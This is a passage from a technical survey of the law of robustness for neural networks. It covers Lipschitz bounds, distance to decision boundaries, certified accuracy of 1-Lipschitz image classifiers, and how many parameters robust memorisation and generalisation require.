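The key step is to show that kinks on distinct hyperplanes cannot cancel. Some point on the kink of neuron j lies on no other kink, because each other hyperplane meets this one only in a set of lower dimension. Near that point, every other neuron is linear, so crossing the kink changes the slope of f by exactly αⱼ. The slope lies between −L and L on both sides, so |αⱼ| ≤ 2L. A smooth function therefore has moderate coefficients in this form, even if the original network had huge weights.

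In one dimension, the function 10⁶·ReLU(x) − 10⁶·ReLU(x − 10⁻⁶) shows the same effect. The two large slopes cancel except on an interval one millionth wide, where the function climbs from 0 to 1, so L is a million. If the two kinks coincided, the terms would cancel completely and the merged neuron would vanish.

Since L bounds all the coefficients, a finite net of functions suffices. The logarithm of the net's size is of order md, up to a logarithmic factor. A union bound over the net then completes the proof. On the sphere, the coefficient bound has an extra geometric factor. It also requires d ≥ 3, because on a circle a kink consists of two isolated points, and kinks at shared points can cancel.

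The method does not extend to smooth activations. For the activation tanh, the combination

[tanh(u·x + η) − tanh(u·x)] / η

has a slope below 1 for every η, but its two coefficients have size 1/η and grow without limit as η shrinks. The smoothness of the function therefore puts no bound on the weights. For arbitrary Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proves the conjecture with one or two neurons, and with three if d is at least of order log(nd), provided that d is below about n/log(nd). Larger networks with general activations remain open, as does the removal of the logarithm. Peter cites Shmalo's theorem and no later progress on the conjecture.

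Shmalo also trained ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions with coin-toss labels, penalising an upper bound on L. The steepest slope was 5.5 with 24 neurons, 4.9 with 96 and 4.75 with 384, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. These networks satisfy the lower bound, but adding neurons made them only slightly smoother. Smoother solutions may exist, since the penalty applied to an upper bound rather than to L itself, and training did not reach the true minimum.

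### What isoperimetry contributes

The proof uses isoperimetry to show that the value of a function with Lipschitz constant L at a random input is rarely more than about L/√d from its average. If the inputs are only assumed to lie in a ball of radius 1, the function can vary by up to 2L, and its typical fluctuation need not be smaller than that by a factor of √d. Wu and colleagues used this weaker fact in the same argument and got a bound of order ε·√(n/p) for any distribution in the unit ball, measured in any norm. Their bound requires the same condition on the parameters as before.

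For n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and ε = σ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Parameters p | With isoperimetry, √(nd/p) | Any bounded inputs, √(n/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 1 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| 154 million | 1 | 0.018 |

The second bound adds almost nothing to the trivial bound that L is at least 1, which holds for any exact fit to labels of both signs in the unit ball. The bound √(n/p) exceeds 1 only when the model has fewer parameters (p) than examples (n), and such a model is generally too small to fit noise exactly. With the explicit constants in Wu and colleagues' theorem and in Peter's result on the number of parameters needed to fit the data, the bound on L is never much above 1 for a model large enough to fit.

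Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may therefore be enough to fit general data smoothly. A weaker lower bound doesn't imply this, and the claim is false for isoperimetric data. It can be nearly true for data of low intrinsic dimension. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere inside a k-dimensional subspace, the law holds with k in place of d, and bump functions need only about nk parameters. With k = 30, a constant L takes about 1.5 million parameters instead of 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law also holds with the intrinsic dimension in place of d on surfaces with sufficiently positive curvature.

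For two-layer networks, the bound Wu and colleagues prove is weaker than the two-layer conjecture by a factor of √d, although they also present it as confirming the conjecture for weights of polynomial size. The conjecture has n divided by the number of neurons, while their bound has n divided by the number of parameters, and these networks have about d times as many parameters as neurons.

Wu and colleagues' other theorem drops the conditions on the model as well. Any function that fits noisy labels on bounded inputs by a margin ε has a Lipschitz constant L of at least order ε·n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. This is because n points in a d-dimensional ball cannot all be much further than n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbours, and nearby points with different labels force a steep slope. Wu and colleagues conclude that very large datasets hurt robustness, but that would require a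 number of examples exponential in d. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and the constants in the theorem divide it by at least 768. The effect could matter only when d is small and the model fits the noise.

### Heavier tails and mixed data

Peter studies exponential concentration, a weaker assumption than isoperimetry that allows distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Under this assumption, the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its average by t falls like exp(−√d·t/L), rather than like exp(−d·t²/(2L²)) as under isoperimetry. For d = 3,072 and L = t = 1, the bound on this probability is about 10⁻²⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶⁶⁷ under isoperimetry. Log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, satisfy a condition of this kind when their spread in every direction is at most of order 1/√d. Examples of log-concave distributions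 include uniform distributions on convex bodies and distributions with independent Laplace coordinates.

Peter proves that the rate √(nd/p) still holds, but only for models of limited size. The quantity p·log(48WJ/ε), which measures how many functions the model contains, can be at most about 61n. Here W is the diameter of the parameter region, and J is how fast the outputs change with the parameters. If the logarithm is 20 and n is 50,000, the limit is about 150,000 parameters. The theorem therefore shows that small models must be steep on log-concave data, but not that a smooth fit needs nd parameters. For log-concave data in general, the bound is also weaker by a factor of √(log d), which would disappear if the KLS conjecture in convex geometry were true.

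The law requires some limit on model size. Peter constructs an extreme family, with exponentially many functions in an exponentially large dimension, that meets every other condition and still fits the noise more smoothly than the law allows. The exact limit is unknown. Bubeck and Sellke had remarked that their method gives a bound of about n√d/p under a Poincaré inequality, a condition that implies exponential concentration. Keeping L constant would then require at least n√d parameters, or about 2.8 million in the running example.

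Isoperimetry prevents a smooth function from being +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, so a distribution with two well-separated classes cannot satisfy it with a small constant. The original theorem therefore allows mixtures, but it uses one isoperimetric constant c for all the components, which must be the largest. Peter replaces this constant with the weighted average. If 99% of the data comes from a component with c = 1 and 1% from a component with c = 100, the average is 1.99, and the bound shrinks by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10. The proof assumes that the label depends only on the input and not on which component produced it.

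### Several outputs and dependent examples

A classifier with K classes usually has K outputs. Peter proves the law at full strength for these models when steepness is measured as the square root of the sum of the outputs' squared Lipschitz constants. When it is measured by the ordinary Lipschitz constant, the bound is smaller by a factor of √K, or about 3.2 with ten classes, unless the noise is independent of the input. The earlier theorem of Das, Batra and Srivastava also covers several outputs, but its bound is smaller by a factor of K.

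Peter's last extension drops the assumption that the examples are independent. The inputs may form a Markov chain, in which each depends only on the one before it, as long as the chain's overall distribution is isoperimetric and the noise in the labels remains independent. The rate is again √(nd/p). However, the theorem only covers models with fewer than one parameter for every 2,700 examples. Models that small cannot fit coin-toss labels exactly, so the theorem is relevant only to fits slightly below the noise level.

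### The loss, the parameter count and the measure of steepness

The results of Das, Batra and Srivastava show that the law does not depend on squared error. The raw parameter count can also be replaced. For models in which at most s of the p parameters are nonzero, Bubeck and Sellke replace p with s plus a term of about s·log p for the choice of which parameters to keep. If 500,000 of 10 million weights remain, that term is about 8 million. Kumar, Luo and Sellke replace that term with the mutual information between the pattern of kept weights and the data. This is at most about 2 million in the same example and units, and it is zero if the pattern does not depend on the data.

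The law depends more on using the Lipschitz constant to measure steepness. This constant is the function's steepest slope anywhere, even if slopes that steep are rare. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared slope over random inputs is exponentially small, because its peaks around the training points occupy almost none of the space. For two-layer networks, the trade-off also disappears if smoothness is measured by the Barron norm, which adds up the sizes of the neurons' weights. A network can then have nearly the smallest possible norm and the smallest possible size at once.

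The table lists what is known when each hypothesis is weakened. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Original hypothesis | Weakest known version | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels (σ² > 0) | None; a small smooth function can fit noiseless labels | No general bound |
| Training error below σ² by ε | Any ε > 0, given enough examples | (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), which vanishes at ε = 0 |
| Parameters of polynomial size | Any size, for two-layer piecewise-linear networks (Shmalo); false for some three-layer networks | ε·√(n/m) |
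| Isoperimetric inputs | Exponential concentration, with model size limited to order n (Peter) | ε·√(nd/p) |
| Isoperimetric inputs | Any bounded inputs (Wu and colleagues) | ε·√(n/p) |
| Isoperimetric inputs and polynomial parameters | Any bounded inputs and any model (Wu and colleagues) | ε·n^(1/d) |
| One constant c for all mixture components | Weighted average c̄ (Peter) | ε·√(nd/(c̄p)) |
| One output | K outputs (Peter) | ε·√(nd/(Kp)) |
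| Independent examples | Markov chain, with far fewer parameters than examples (Peter) | ε·√(nd/p) |
| Squared loss | Losses minimised by the average label (Das, Batra and Srivastava) | Order √(nd/p) for fixed margin and K |
| Raw parameter count p | Effective count q for sparse networks (Kumar, Luo and Sellke) | (ε/σ)·√(nd/q) |

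## Does a large Lipschitz constant mean a classifier is easy to fool?

Under the law of robustness, a small model that fits noisy labels has a large Lipschitz constant L. Whether that makes the model easy to fool depends on where its score is steep.

### Two scores for the same classifier

Suppose there are two training inputs on the number line, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. Let the score be −1 below −0.005 and +1 above 0.005, with a straight ramp in between. The ramp rises by 2 over a width of 0.01, so L = 200. The margin guarantee m/L covers only perturbations shorter than 0.005, but either input can move by 0.995 before its score changes and by 1 before its predicted label changes.

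Now take 0.01·x as the score. L is 0.01, which is 20,000 times smaller, yet an input at 0.002 changes its label if it moves just past zero. Its margin is 0.00002. Dividing the margin by L gives 0.002, which equals the input's distance from zero, so the guarantee is exact here.

The two scores have the same sign everywhere, so they define the same classifier, which is robust at ±1 and fragile near zero. Robustness at an input depends on its margin relative to the steepness of the score nearby. The law requires the model to reproduce labels of ±1, which rules out mere rescaling, but L can still differ between scores that define the same classifier. The ramp and the score x both reproduce the labels exactly, with L = 200 and L = 1 respectively.

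Arguments about real networks often start one step earlier, from the size of the weights. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the usual reasoning, in which large layer norms make L large, a large L makes the score steep near the data, and a steep score lets small perturbations change the prediction. The paper proves that this reasoning can fail in two ways. A network's layers can have arbitrarily large norms while L is 0. For example, the function ReLU(−K·ReLU(K·x)) is zero for every x, however large K is. A robust classifier can also have an arbitrarily large L, as the ramp does if we make it narrower.

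For some networks, L isn't finite. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that the standard attention layer, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. We can't infer from that alone how a transformer behaves near a particular photograph.

### The slope near an input

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, argued that an ideal robust classifier would look much like the ramp, nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between the classes. A global constant reflects only the transitions. They proposed a local one instead. Choose a radius R around the input x, and let L_R be the steepest slope within that radius. Then no perturbation shorter than

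min( m / L_R , R )

changes the label. The limit R is needed because L_R covers only slopes inside the ball. We can choose whichever R gives the best result. For the ramp and the input +1, R = 0.995 gives L_R = 0 and a guarantee of 0.995, against a true distance of 1.

In their experiments, the local bounds on the slope were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. They worked with kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation their bound requires grows rapidly with depth. For deeper networks, an attack algorithm can search for the steepest change near an input, as *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) describes. This search can miss steeper directions, so a radius calculated from it is an estimate and not a guarantee. The same paper notes that the local constants of adversarially trained networks can be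 much smaller than their global ones.

Ordinarily trained networks can be steep right next to real images. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin fell from 10.2 to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. A network built to have L = 1 had a far smaller margin at the same photograph, but its prediction was guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24.

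*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares an ordinary network with one trained under a penalty on its slopes. At every radius from 1/256 to 1/2, the second network had smaller estimated local Lipschitz constants, and attacks on it succeeded less often. The smaller constants are expected, since the penalty was meant to reduce slopes. The lower attack success supports the link between local steepness and robustness, though the comparison covers only two networks.

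We could also handle the ramp without a local constant by replacing its score with x, which gives the same decisions and has a global constant of 1. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) generalizes this by showing that if a local constant certifies a set of points for one model, then some other model can certify them with a global constant. In general, we can replace the score with the signed distance function. For a two-class classifier f, let s(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with the other label, with a plus sign if f(x) = +1 and a minus sign if f(x) = −1. Then s is 1-Lipschitz over the whole input space, and its absolute value at x is exactly the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

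### A law about distance to the boundary

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues use this function to restate the law of robustness without the Lipschitz constant. They define the class stability S(f) as the average of |s(x)| over the input distribution. S(f) depends only on the labels f gives, so rescaling the score or sharpening a ramp doesn't change it.

They assume isoperimetric inputs in a bounded region and a finite family of N classifiers. Here p stands for log N, which must be at least n. The best classifier in the family must also err on at least a share ε of new inputs, because of label noise or because the family is too limited. Then, for large enough n, with high probability every classifier whose training error is at least ε below that of the best classifier has

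S(f) ≤ (1/ε) · √(p/(nd))

up to constants, or at most about √(log(1/ε)/d) if that is larger.

The proof replaces f with a smoother function that matches it on most inputs. Since s is 1-Lipschitz, isoperimetry keeps |s(x)| close to its average S, and when c = 1, at most a fraction 2·exp(−dS²/8) of inputs lie within S/2 of the boundary. Everywhere else, f equals 2s/S clipped to the range from −1 to 1. This clipped function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/S, so Bubeck and Sellke's bound on overfitting applies to it with 2/S in place of L.

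This version assumes that the input region is path-connected and that the set of inputs labelled +1 is closed. Without those conditions, von Berg and colleagues prove a weaker bound on overfitting, which limits S only to at most order p/(n√d). For n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and fixed ε, a stability of order 1 then requires p to be about 2.8 million instead of 154 million. The difference may come from the method of proof, because s is 2-Lipschitz even on a disconnected region. If two inputs have different labels, the distance from each to the opposite label is at most the distance between them.

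Unlike a large L, a small S does mean that a classifier is easy to fool, because at least half of all inputs lie within 2S of the boundary.

However, isoperimetry keeps S small in many cases, whatever the number of parameters. If a classifier gives each label to at least 10% of new inputs, almost every input is close to both regions, and S is at most about 5/√d. For d = 3,072, this bound is about 0.09. So on a single isoperimetric distribution, the required model size matters only for classifiers that give nearly all new inputs the same label. The result matters more for mixtures, where the classes can be well separated, and the paper notes that its framework extends to them.

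The same substitution also works at the training inputs. Suppose f labels every training input correctly and each lies at least r from the boundary. Then s/r, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, fits the labels exactly with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. The union bound for coin-toss labels applies to these functions too, because there are no more of them than there are classifiers. For a network of fixed design with 50,000 parameters of 32 bits and 50,000 evenly split labels, that bound was L ≥ 5.8. So if such a network fits all the labels, some training input lies within about 0.17 of a point that the network labels differently. Two random inputs are about 1.41 apart, so the boundary could be up to 0.7 from both. An individual network with a large L may be robust, but no network in a small enough family can fit random labels and be robust at every training input.

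Infinite families are harder to handle because close parameters can give very different labels. With the score w·tanh(x), moving w from slightly above zero to slightly below it flips every label. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use another measure, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This is never more than S, but it can be much less. For the ramp it is 0.005, while S is 1. So the result for infinite families has the same weakness as the original law. This matters less in practice, because networks stored in a fixed number format form a finite family.

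They measured S by attacking networks that had reached at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, S increased with width and then levelled off, both for fully connected networks up to 2,048 neurons wide (about 36 million weights) and for convolutional ones. The theoretical limit on S keeps rising with p throughout this range, so it can't explain the plateau. The paper suggests that stability levels off as networks approach the best classifier available to them, although test accuracy was only around 50%.

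Training time also affected S. In eight-layer networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, S fell with width when training stopped at 99% accuracy, because wider networks reached that accuracy sooner and so trained for less time. When every network trained for seven epochs (passes through the data), S again rose with width.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Since every classifier has a 1-Lipschitz score, a designer can require L = 1 without ruling out any decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove this for two-class classifiers whose classes are closed sets, and show that the score can have a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to follow a nearly fractal boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake. Another network reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after they replaced the labels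 with random ones.

A 1-Lipschitz network can memorise random labels without contradicting the law, because classifying an input correctly takes only a positive margin, while the law concerns scores that reproduce the labels numerically. In the two-class case, if every training input has a margin of at least m, then dividing the score by m and clipping it gives an exact fit with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/m. The law then limits m to about √(p/(nd)), so a small 1-Lipschitz network can fit random labels only with small margins.

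Designers often use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, to keep every layer 1-Lipschitz and make the product of the layers' constants a tight bound. The activation also matters because, as Brau and colleagues explain, simple stacks of constrained ReLU layers can't represent even the absolute value function without losing slope. Networks that sort small groups of values instead of applying ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, and so can ReLU networks whose layers add their input back to their output. These theorems don't bound how large the network must be.

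The loss determines how the network uses its limited slope. The usual loss keeps falling as margins grow, but a network with L = 1 can't enlarge its margins everywhere at once. Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a number τ before computing the loss, which has the same effect as allowing L = τ. With a large τ, the network fits difficult examples but has small margins, while with a small τ it enlarges the average margin but may ignore small groups of examples. As τ approaches zero, its error can be close to 50% even when the two classes don't overlap. With a well-chosen τ, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they attribute the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks partly to the default setting τ = 1.

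### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

A network's certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that it labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size.

The best results found for 1-Lipschitz networks are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). LipNeXt keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which makes very large networks practical. The table compares its largest models with BRONet, the leading design of the previous year, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). All radii are in the ℓ2 norm, and 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 stand for 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

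| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Unaltered images | r = 0.14 | r = 0.28 | r = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
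| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

The CIFAR models and the ImageNet BRONet also trained on synthetic images. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters labels 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1.

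Larger networks can have higher certified accuracy, but not in every setting. Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 of the ImageNet classes by making the network four times as wide. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-parameter model's accuracy at radius 0.42 to 54.9%, a far larger change than any they got from size alone on CIFAR-10.

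These guarantees do not extend to larger perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm. A BRONet that labels 81.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly gets 68.8% right under an ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255, but only 21.0% at 8/255. A perturbation of size 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest certified radius in the table. Networks designed for the ℓ∞ norm have a certified accuracy of about 35% at 8/255, but they label only about half of the unaltered images correctly.

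The certificates also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that even a formally verified certifier that computes exactly issued false certificates, because the network itself still rounds. An adversary who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Underestimating L also makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues warn that this happens when a common method for computing a layer's constant is stopped early, because the method approaches the true value from below.

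Researchers disagree about why the margins of these networks are still small. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) reports that guarantees were about as weak on training data as on new data, and that larger networks and longer training did little to improve them. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* attributes the small margins to limited capacity. The gains from width in LipNeXt fit that explanation better, but LipNeXt also introduced a new architecture and training method. None of these experiments determined the largest margins that a network of a given size could achieve.

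## How large must a network be to label whole neighbourhoods correctly, in training and on new data?

A classifier with a large Lipschitz constant can still label a whole neighbourhood of every training input correctly, so the law of robustness does not determine how many parameters this takes. Other theorems bound the number directly. It grows at most polynomially with n and d for a training set, but for new data it can grow exponentially with d, at least for some distributions.

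### Memorising single points

If a ReLU network architecture can fit every labelling of some set of n points, its VC dimension is at least n. An architecture with p parameters has a VC dimension of at most order p², so p must be at least of order √n. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed that order √n parameters are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, as Kim, Moon and Yun recount in *The Cost of Robustness* (2025).

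For n = 50,000, √n is about 224. A network with that few parameters can store 50,000 labels only because each parameter holds about 224 bits, and it needs hundreds of layers to read them out. In a network with a fixed number of layers, the VC dimension grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters p, and memorisation takes close to n parameters. Photographs require more parameters in either case, since connecting one neuron to 3,072 inputs takes 3,072 weights.

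### Two neighbourhoods can fix many labels

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that robust memorisation requires a larger VC dimension. If a class of classifiers can robustly memorise any n inputs lying more than 2r apart, whatever their labels, its VC dimension is at least of order nd.

The proof shows that there are about nd/2 points that the class can label in every possible way, even though the assumption covers only n neighbourhoods. Kim and colleagues use a version that is easy to check by hand. To label the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) plus, minus and plus, we put a training input labelled plus at (1, −1, 1) and one labelled minus at (−1, 1, −1). These two inputs are 3.46 apart, so their neighbourhoods stay disjoint up to a radius of 1.73. Each point lies 1.41 from the training input that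 has its intended label, so a classifier that robustly memorises both inputs at a radius of 1.5 must label all three points as intended. For any other labelling, we change the signs of the coordinates in the training inputs.

In d dimensions, two training inputs can fix d labels in this way. Repeating the arrangement in n/2 distant places fixes the labels of nd/2 points. Since a network with p parameters has a VC dimension at most of order p², it needs at least about √(nd) parameters. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that is about 12,400, compared with 224 for ordinary memorisation. If the number of layers is fixed, the requirement is close to nd, or 154 million.

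Bubeck and Sellke describe this theorem as a restricted version of their law for constant L. It doesn't require label noise or isoperimetry, but it applies only to classes that can handle every well-separated training set.

The arrangement also needs neighbourhoods that almost touch. The radius has to be at least 82% of half the distance between the two training inputs to fix three labels, and at least 99.98% to fix all 3,072.

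### The cost at each radius

Kim and colleagues worked out how the required network size depends on the radius r. Let a be half the smallest distance between training inputs with different labels, and let ρ = r/a. Robust memorisation is possible only for ρ below 1, because beyond that some neighbourhoods with different labels overlap. Distances measured in CIFAR-10 give a ρ of about 0.3 at the usual ℓ∞ radius, although their main theorems use the ℓ2 norm.

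If networks with p parameters can robustly memorise every training set at ratio ρ, then p must be at least of order

(ρ² · min(n, d) + 1) · d + min( 1/√(1 − ρ²), √d ) · √n

The second term comes from the arrangement above, in which two training inputs fix about 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. At ρ = 0.3, this term exceeds √n by only 5%.

The first term comes from the width of the first layer. Suppose the origin has the label minus and the d unit vectors along the axes have the label plus. Then a = 1/2 and r = ρ/2. A first layer with m neurons computes m weighted sums, so it gives the same output for any two inputs with the same m sums. The differences between such inputs form a subspace of dimension at least d − m. A point near the origin and a point near an axis vector need different labels, and their difference can be any vector within ρ of that axis vector. The subspace must therefore stay at least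 ρ away from every axis vector. The squared distances from the axis vectors to a subspace of dimension d − m add up to m, so at least one of them is at most m/d. Hence ρ² ≤ m/d, and the first layer needs at least ρ²d neurons. For d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.3, that is 277 neurons, with about 851,000 weights and biases.

In the other direction, Kim and colleagues constructed networks for three ranges of ρ. Leaving out logarithms and the d weights that any network needs for its inputs, their sizes are:

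| Range of ρ | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2), with small errors |
| From there to 1 | n · d² · ρ⁴ |

In the lowest range, the required network size grows at the same rate as for ordinary memorisation. The first layer projects the inputs into a space with about log n dimensions. This multiplies the distances between training inputs by about √(log n / d), while the neighbourhoods keep their radius. The network then divides this lower-dimensional space into a grid of cubes, numbers the cubes, and memorises a label for each number with the √n construction.

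This works if each neighbourhood fits inside a single cube, which we can arrange by shifting the grid. Along each axis, a training input rules out the shifts that would put a cube wall too close to it. In the construction, each input rules out 2/(3n) of all shifts, so n inputs rule out at most two-thirds, and some shift always works. To keep each input's share this small, the neighbourhoods must be smaller than the cubes by a factor of order n, which is why n appears in the limit on ρ.

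For larger ρ, no single shift suits all the inputs, so the network splits them into groups and uses a different shift for each group. Errors remain in thin regions along the cube walls. Kim and colleagues can make these regions an arbitrarily small fraction of each neighbourhood, but an adversary can still find them by searching. Allowing some neurons to have discontinuous outputs removes the errors. An earlier construction by Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, which Kim and colleagues also analyse, avoids them with ordinary ReLU neurons and about n parameters, for ρ up to 1/√d. In the highest range of ρ, the projection must keep about ρ²d dimensions. The network then has about n layers of about that width, which gives n · (ρ²d)² parameters.

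For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the bounds are as follows, with the input weights included but constants and logarithms left out.

| ρ | Parameters needed | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 15,000 (with small errors) |
| 0.3 | 850,000 | 3.8 billion |
| 0.9 | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

With a dataset of this size, a network can be robust without being larger only if ρ is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Two images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 55 apart, so r is then at most 0.000002. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot record a change that small, because a single step in one colour value is a change of 0.004, about 2,000 times as large.

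At ρ = 0.3 the two bounds differ by a factor of several thousand, and the true number is unknown. Part of the difference comes from which weights are counted. Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros, while Li and colleagues count only the nonzero weights. Li and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about nd nonzero weights suffice whenever ρ is below 1/2. Here nd is 154 million.

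All these constructions set the weights by hand. Gao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss in sufficiently wide networks, against the attack used in training, but the width their analysis needs can be exponential in d. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, proved that polynomial width and running time are enough for ReLU networks, under assumptions they regard as natural.

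### How a small robust network fits with the law

Under the law of robustness, fitting 50,000 coin-toss labels with L = 1 takes about 154 million parameters. Kim and colleagues' smallest networks robustly memorise the same labels with a few thousand parameters. The two results are compatible because the law limits only how smooth a network of a given size can be, and these small networks are extremely steep at the cube walls, where the cube number jumps.

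The limit on distance to the decision boundary is harder to avoid. By the argument in the previous section, if one of N classifiers fits coin-toss labels on random inputs, some training input lies within about √(log N/(nd)) of its boundary. The smallest networks have about √n weights of √n bits each, or n bits in total, so log N is of order n. The limit on the distance is then about 1/√d, or 0.018. For random points on a sphere of radius 1, the range of neighbourhood radii that requires no larger network ends at about 5 × 10⁻⁸, far below that limit.

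In the middle range, the number of weights rises with ρ, but the bits per weight fall, and the total stays at about n bits. This range ends at ρ = 1/(5√d), close to the point where the law would require more than n bits. At a fixed ρ, the law requires on the order of nd bits, and Kim and colleagues' networks for that range have far more bits than this.

It matters whether we count bits or parameters, because real networks store each parameter in a fixed number of bits. At 32 bits each, order nd bits means order nd parameters. The constants make the requirement much smaller than nd. With them included, the same argument requires roughly 70,000 parameters for random inputs, ρ = 0.3 and 50,000 evenly split labels.

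### New data

For new data, the classifier has to be right around every possible input. Li and colleagues first assumed only that the two classes lie at least 2a apart. Under this assumption, a network with about (1/((1 − ρ)a))^d parameters can have zero robust error at ratio ρ. But under this assumption alone, some pairs of classes need exponentially many parameters even for ordinary accuracy, so the result does not show how many extra parameters robustness requires.

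They therefore turned to classes that a hyperplane separates. A linear rule with d + 1 parameters classifies such data perfectly, and an efficient algorithm can learn one with standard error β from about d/β² examples. Yet for some such pairs of classes, every ReLU network with fewer than about (1/(2a))^((d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant, even when the perturbation radius is an arbitrarily small fraction of a.

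The proof constructs the classes from a table. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input place it on a grid with K values per coordinate, where K is 1/(2a) rounded down. The table assigns plus or minus to each of the K^(d−1) grid positions, in any pattern. The last coordinate is just above 1/2 if the label is plus and just below if it is minus. A rule that uses only the last coordinate makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. But an adversary can set that coordinate to exactly 1/2, so a robust classifier must encode the table to get the label from the grid position.

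With d = 3 and K = 5 there are 25 positions and about 34 million possible tables. Suppose that for every table some network with M parameters makes no robust errors. Li and colleagues combine all these networks into one design with about M³ parameters. This design can label the K^(d−1) midpoints in every possible way by changing its weights, so its VC dimension is at least K^(d−1). Its VC dimension is also at most of order (M³)², so M must be at least about K^((d−1)/6). A counting argument extends this to networks that get up to 10% of the positions wrong, because getting 90% of every table right still requires a VC dimension of about K^(d−1)/20. For K = 5 and d = 3,072, the bound on M is about 10³⁵⁷.

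This bound is for the worst table. A small network can represent labels that follow a simple rule. If the labels follow no rule, a larger network alone would not help, because a learner has no way to guess the label of a position it has never seen and would need examples from most of the 5³⁰⁷¹ positions.

Real images need not resemble the worst table. People can still recognise a photograph after a slight perturbation, so the information that survives has a good deal of regularity. Li and colleagues similarly say that their first theorem does not rule out further structure in real data that makes robust classification possible. They nevertheless conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than poor training algorithms, explains why robust accuracy drops on new data.

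One such structure is low dimension. Images may lie close to a surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of k slightly above 10 for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet. For data on such a surface, Li and colleagues prove that a number of parameters roughly exponential in k is enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

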